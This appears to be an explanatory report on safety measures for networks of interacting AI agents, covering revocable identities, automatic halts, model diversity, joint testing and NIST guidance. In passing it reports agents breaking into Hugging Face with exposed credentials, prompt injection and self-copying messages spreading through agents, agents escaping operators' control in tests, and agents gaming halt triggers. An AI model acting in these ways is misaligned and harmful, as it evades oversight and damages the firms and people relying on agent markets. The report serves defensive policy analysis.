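Few agents seem to interact with agents run by strangers yet, so companies and governments can still influence how those interactions will work. The main proposals are to give agents identities that an authority can withdraw, to halt or slow agents automatically, to spread agents across more underlying models, and to test rival developers' agents together. Two papers by Google DeepMind researchers cover much of this.

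### A separate economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. The more permeable such an economy is, the more easily a crisis inside it can reach the human economy. They expect that, unless something changes, an agent economy will emerge by accident and be highly permeable.

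In a less permeable version, the bakery's purchasing agent might pay the mill in credits, a currency that only agents use. If an invoice listed 40 pallets of flour instead of 40 sacks, the mill would still ship the pallets, but the bakery's agent would pay for them in credits. The bakery's bank account would lose money only when the bakery bought more credits, and the exchange could require a person's approval above a certain sum.

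Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents create value by affecting the world outside, and that no single company controls how permeable the economy is. A mill that took only agent credits would lose customers to one that took dollars. The x402 payments that outsiders can count use a currency tied to the dollar, so no such barrier separates them from the wider economy. They recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as agents that manage a university campus's electricity.

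### General intelligence from many limited agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

Agents have different tools and skills, and agent protocols let them find and hire each other. A cheap specialist is often a better buy than the most capable model. To report on a company's finances, one agent could find the filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse the trends, and a coordinator could write the summary. One concern is that a better coordinator might suddenly make a whole network much more capable, and nobody would have tested the network, even though developers test their own models before release.

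The evidence for this is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that groups of agents clearly beat single agents on some tasks, including financial analysis, but did no better overall. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned things together that none could have learned alone, but nearly all ran on one model, and they had one owner. The argument also relies partly on the limits of single agents. The paper puts most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours, whereas METR's estimates had passed 16 hours by spring 2026. If one model can do almost everything, specialists add less ability, though they may still be cheaper.

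Most of the paper's safeguards would be useful even if patchwork AGI never appeared, because agents that can only process invoices can still pass a false one to each other.

### Identities that someone can withdraw

Under the second paper's proposal, every agent would have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, listed in a central directory and tied to its owner's verified legal identity. If the mill's agent sent false invoices, a victim could trace them to the mill. The directory could then withdraw the agent's credentials, and other agents would refuse its messages.

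Withdrawing a faulty agent's access cuts its outgoing links, but it has to happen fast enough. If an agent contacts its ten counterparts one by one over an hour and would cause 1.2 further failures on average, someone has to withdraw its access within 50 minutes to bring that average below 1. If the agent contacts all ten in a second, knowing its identity only helps with the clean-up.

Criminals can leave their agents unregistered, so identification stops them only if other agents refuse to deal with unregistered ones. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of making such dealings illegal. Not every agent would have to refuse. An attack with a reproduction number of 1.2 dies out if slightly more than a sixth of agents, spread evenly through the network, refuse. With a reproduction number of 2.4, as in the Moltbook example, about 58% would have to refuse.

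But an attacker can also use an honest agent's identity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used valid credentials that people had left exposed, and a prompt injection works through an agent with a valid registration. Identification doesn't prevent honest mistakes either, since the invoice for 40 pallets really comes from the mill.

A directory also has drawbacks. To stop one person from registering thousands of agents, as people did on Moltbook, its operator might have to require proof that a unique human is behind each account, such as an iris scan. Whoever controlled the directory could shut out competitors. And if every agent had to consult it before each deal, an outage would stop all their deals at once, creating a new common-cause failure.

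As of late 2026, official US work has produced principles but no working system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments in February and received more than 600. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) made NIST's case for agent identity in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record of its actions that it can't alter. Many agents now borrow a person's login, so a bank can't tell whether the person or the agent made a payment. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans to demonstrate them in practice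 next.

Asking people to approve each action isn't a reliable safeguard. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, warned of "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST has pointed to a "flight plan" as one alternative. A person approves a range of actions in advance, and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range.

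Copies of an agent are harder to handle. If a thousand copies share one identity, withdrawing it because of one faulty copy also stops the other 999. If each copy has its own identity, a fault they all share means withdrawing a thousand identities.

### Halts and speed limits

Automatic halts would loosen the coupling between agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that if transactions between agents suddenly multiplied, the market could first raise their cost, then limit how often particular agents may act, and finally pause everything nonessential until people had worked out what was wrong. The best-known precedent is the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash. However, a halt can't undo payments that have already gone through.

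Speed limits are simpler because they work without anyone having to recognise a failure first. A limit at the right point might have contained the flood from the router that overwhelmed the Federal Aviation Administration's network. But someone has to enforce the limit, and at least one Moltbook account posted far more than the forum's rules allowed. A limit on each agent also does little against an owner who can register a thousand agents, so it works best together with identification.

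The paper also discusses a tiny tax on each interaction. At a tenth of a cent, a flour order would cost almost the same as it does now, while an agent that sent a million messages would owe $1,000. The tax would add about 2% to the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents.

The main drawback of halts is false alarms. A monitor that checks the market every minute and wrongly halts it once in 10,000 checks would cause about 53 false halts a year, or roughly one a week. Someone would also have to decide in advance which agents are essential. An agent that orders a hospital's blood presumably is, but it is less clear whether the one that orders its flour is too.

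Halting one marketplace can also cause problems in others. Suppose ten equally busy marketplaces each halt if their traffic rises 10% above normal. If one halts and its customers move evenly to the other nine, traffic there rises by 11%, and all nine halt too. The marketplaces could prevent this by holding orders until trading resumes, or by halting together. US regulators can impose joint halts on stock exchanges, but no regulator seems to have that power over agent marketplaces around the world.

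Agents may also learn to stay just below the level that triggers a halt. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to be secret and to change over time. That would make the triggers harder to game, but an honest firm couldn't plan for a halt or easily check whether the operator had treated it fairly.

Outside finance, the closest thing to an official standard covers stopping agents within one organisation. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents under training or evaluation escape their operator's control. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include ways to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that operators should confirm containment before agents resume work. This advice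 is relevant because OpenAI restarted its tests in July before it understood what its agents were doing.

The practices are less suited to cascades between companies. They define a control incident as an agent acting without instructions, and they count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. A self-copying message that took over thousands of agents might therefore not count as a control incident, though it would presumably count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

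### More than one model

Spreading agents over several models and cloud providers limits the damage from a common-cause failure, but it makes failures more frequent because more models can fail. The table is based on the assumptions that each model has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure, independent of the others, and that damage grows with the square of the share of agents affected, so a failure that affects twice as many agents does four times the harm.

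| Equally popular models | Chance of at least one failure a year | Agents hit by each failure | Expected damage (one model = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 50% | 51 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 25% | 26 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 11 |

If damage grew only in proportion to the number of agents, the last column would be 100 in every row. Variety therefore helps most where firms depend on one another in a crisis, such as when hospitals take each other's patients. The benefit shrinks if the models share weaknesses, as the formula for correlated errors showed for trading agents, or if they all run on one cloud provider.

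Variety can also give attackers a way in. If agents trust each other, an attacker needs to fool only the weakest model.

A firm that chooses a less common model has to test its agents on that model, which may be worse than the popular one. Most of the benefit goes to other firms, so each firm has a reason to pick the most popular model and hope that others don't.

Insurance might change this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest premiums that reflect an agent's risk, though they don't apply the idea to variety. An insurer with a thousand clients on one model could receive a thousand claims on the same day, so it has reason to charge them more. Variety is the least developed of the four measures as a policy. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends research into how to preserve it, but gives no target or cost estimate.

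### Testing rivals' agents together

Joint tests could show which links between agents pass on faults before millions of agents use those links, though the tests don't cut any links themselves. Testers would connect agents from different developers, plant errors and count how many pass from one agent to another.

The number of tests rises quickly with the number of models. Ten models make 90 combinations, since each could pass an error to nine others. A reasonably precise estimate needs 860 planted errors per combination, or 77,400 trials in total. Updating one model would mean repeating 15,480 of them. Computers could run short trials cheaply, but trials of week-long tasks would cost more, and tests of pairs can't show how a large network behaves.

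Developers would also have to let rivals' agents interact with unreleased models. Competition law may discourage them from even discussing this. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies that signed it are to meet regularly to set safety standards. This may ease the worry about competition law, but none of the accord's four commitments is to test agents together.

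Developers who add safety checks need some reward, because the checks make their agents slower and more expensive. Slower agents may lose sales, since the first offer usually won in Microsoft's simulated market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let certified agents charge more, but this would work only if buyers cared more about the certificate than about speed.

In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, national AI institutes from several countries pooled their methods to test agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. They were mainly working out how to test individual agents, not how agents from rival developers affect each other. NIST launched a testbed programme in July 2026, but it measures models' performance on data withheld from their developers rather than interactions between agents.

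### Up to $10 million for a new field

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on these questions. The partners are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call has four priorities:

1. realistic test environments for agents with different owners;
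2. the science of how networks of agents behave and fail;
3. stress tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments;
4. ways to monitor and control large groups of agents.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet" (Heaven, 2026, *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*). This slightly understates earlier work, because computer scientists have studied interacting software agents for decades, and the call itself cites work from 1986. But SIPRI's essay described a lack of testing across laboratories, which supports his main point.

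The $10 million fund is small for the task, enough for only ten grants at the maximum of $1 million. At list prices, it would pay for the agents that 17 typical OpenAI researchers use in a working year. A realistic test with hundreds of the best agents could use up a grant quickly, and Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites research on whether smaller models can stand in for them.

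The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026 but don't appear to have done so by early December. The Cooperative AI Foundation's page of the same title says projects last one or two years, so those that start in early 2027 would finish between early 2028 and early 2029. Shah told Heaven in June that in only a few months there would be enough agents across the economy for the risks to become a real concern. If he is right, most of the results will arrive after companies have chosen their protocols. Schmidt Sciences expects those choices to be hard to reverse, and asks researchers to strengthen the protocols already in use instead of designing replacements.
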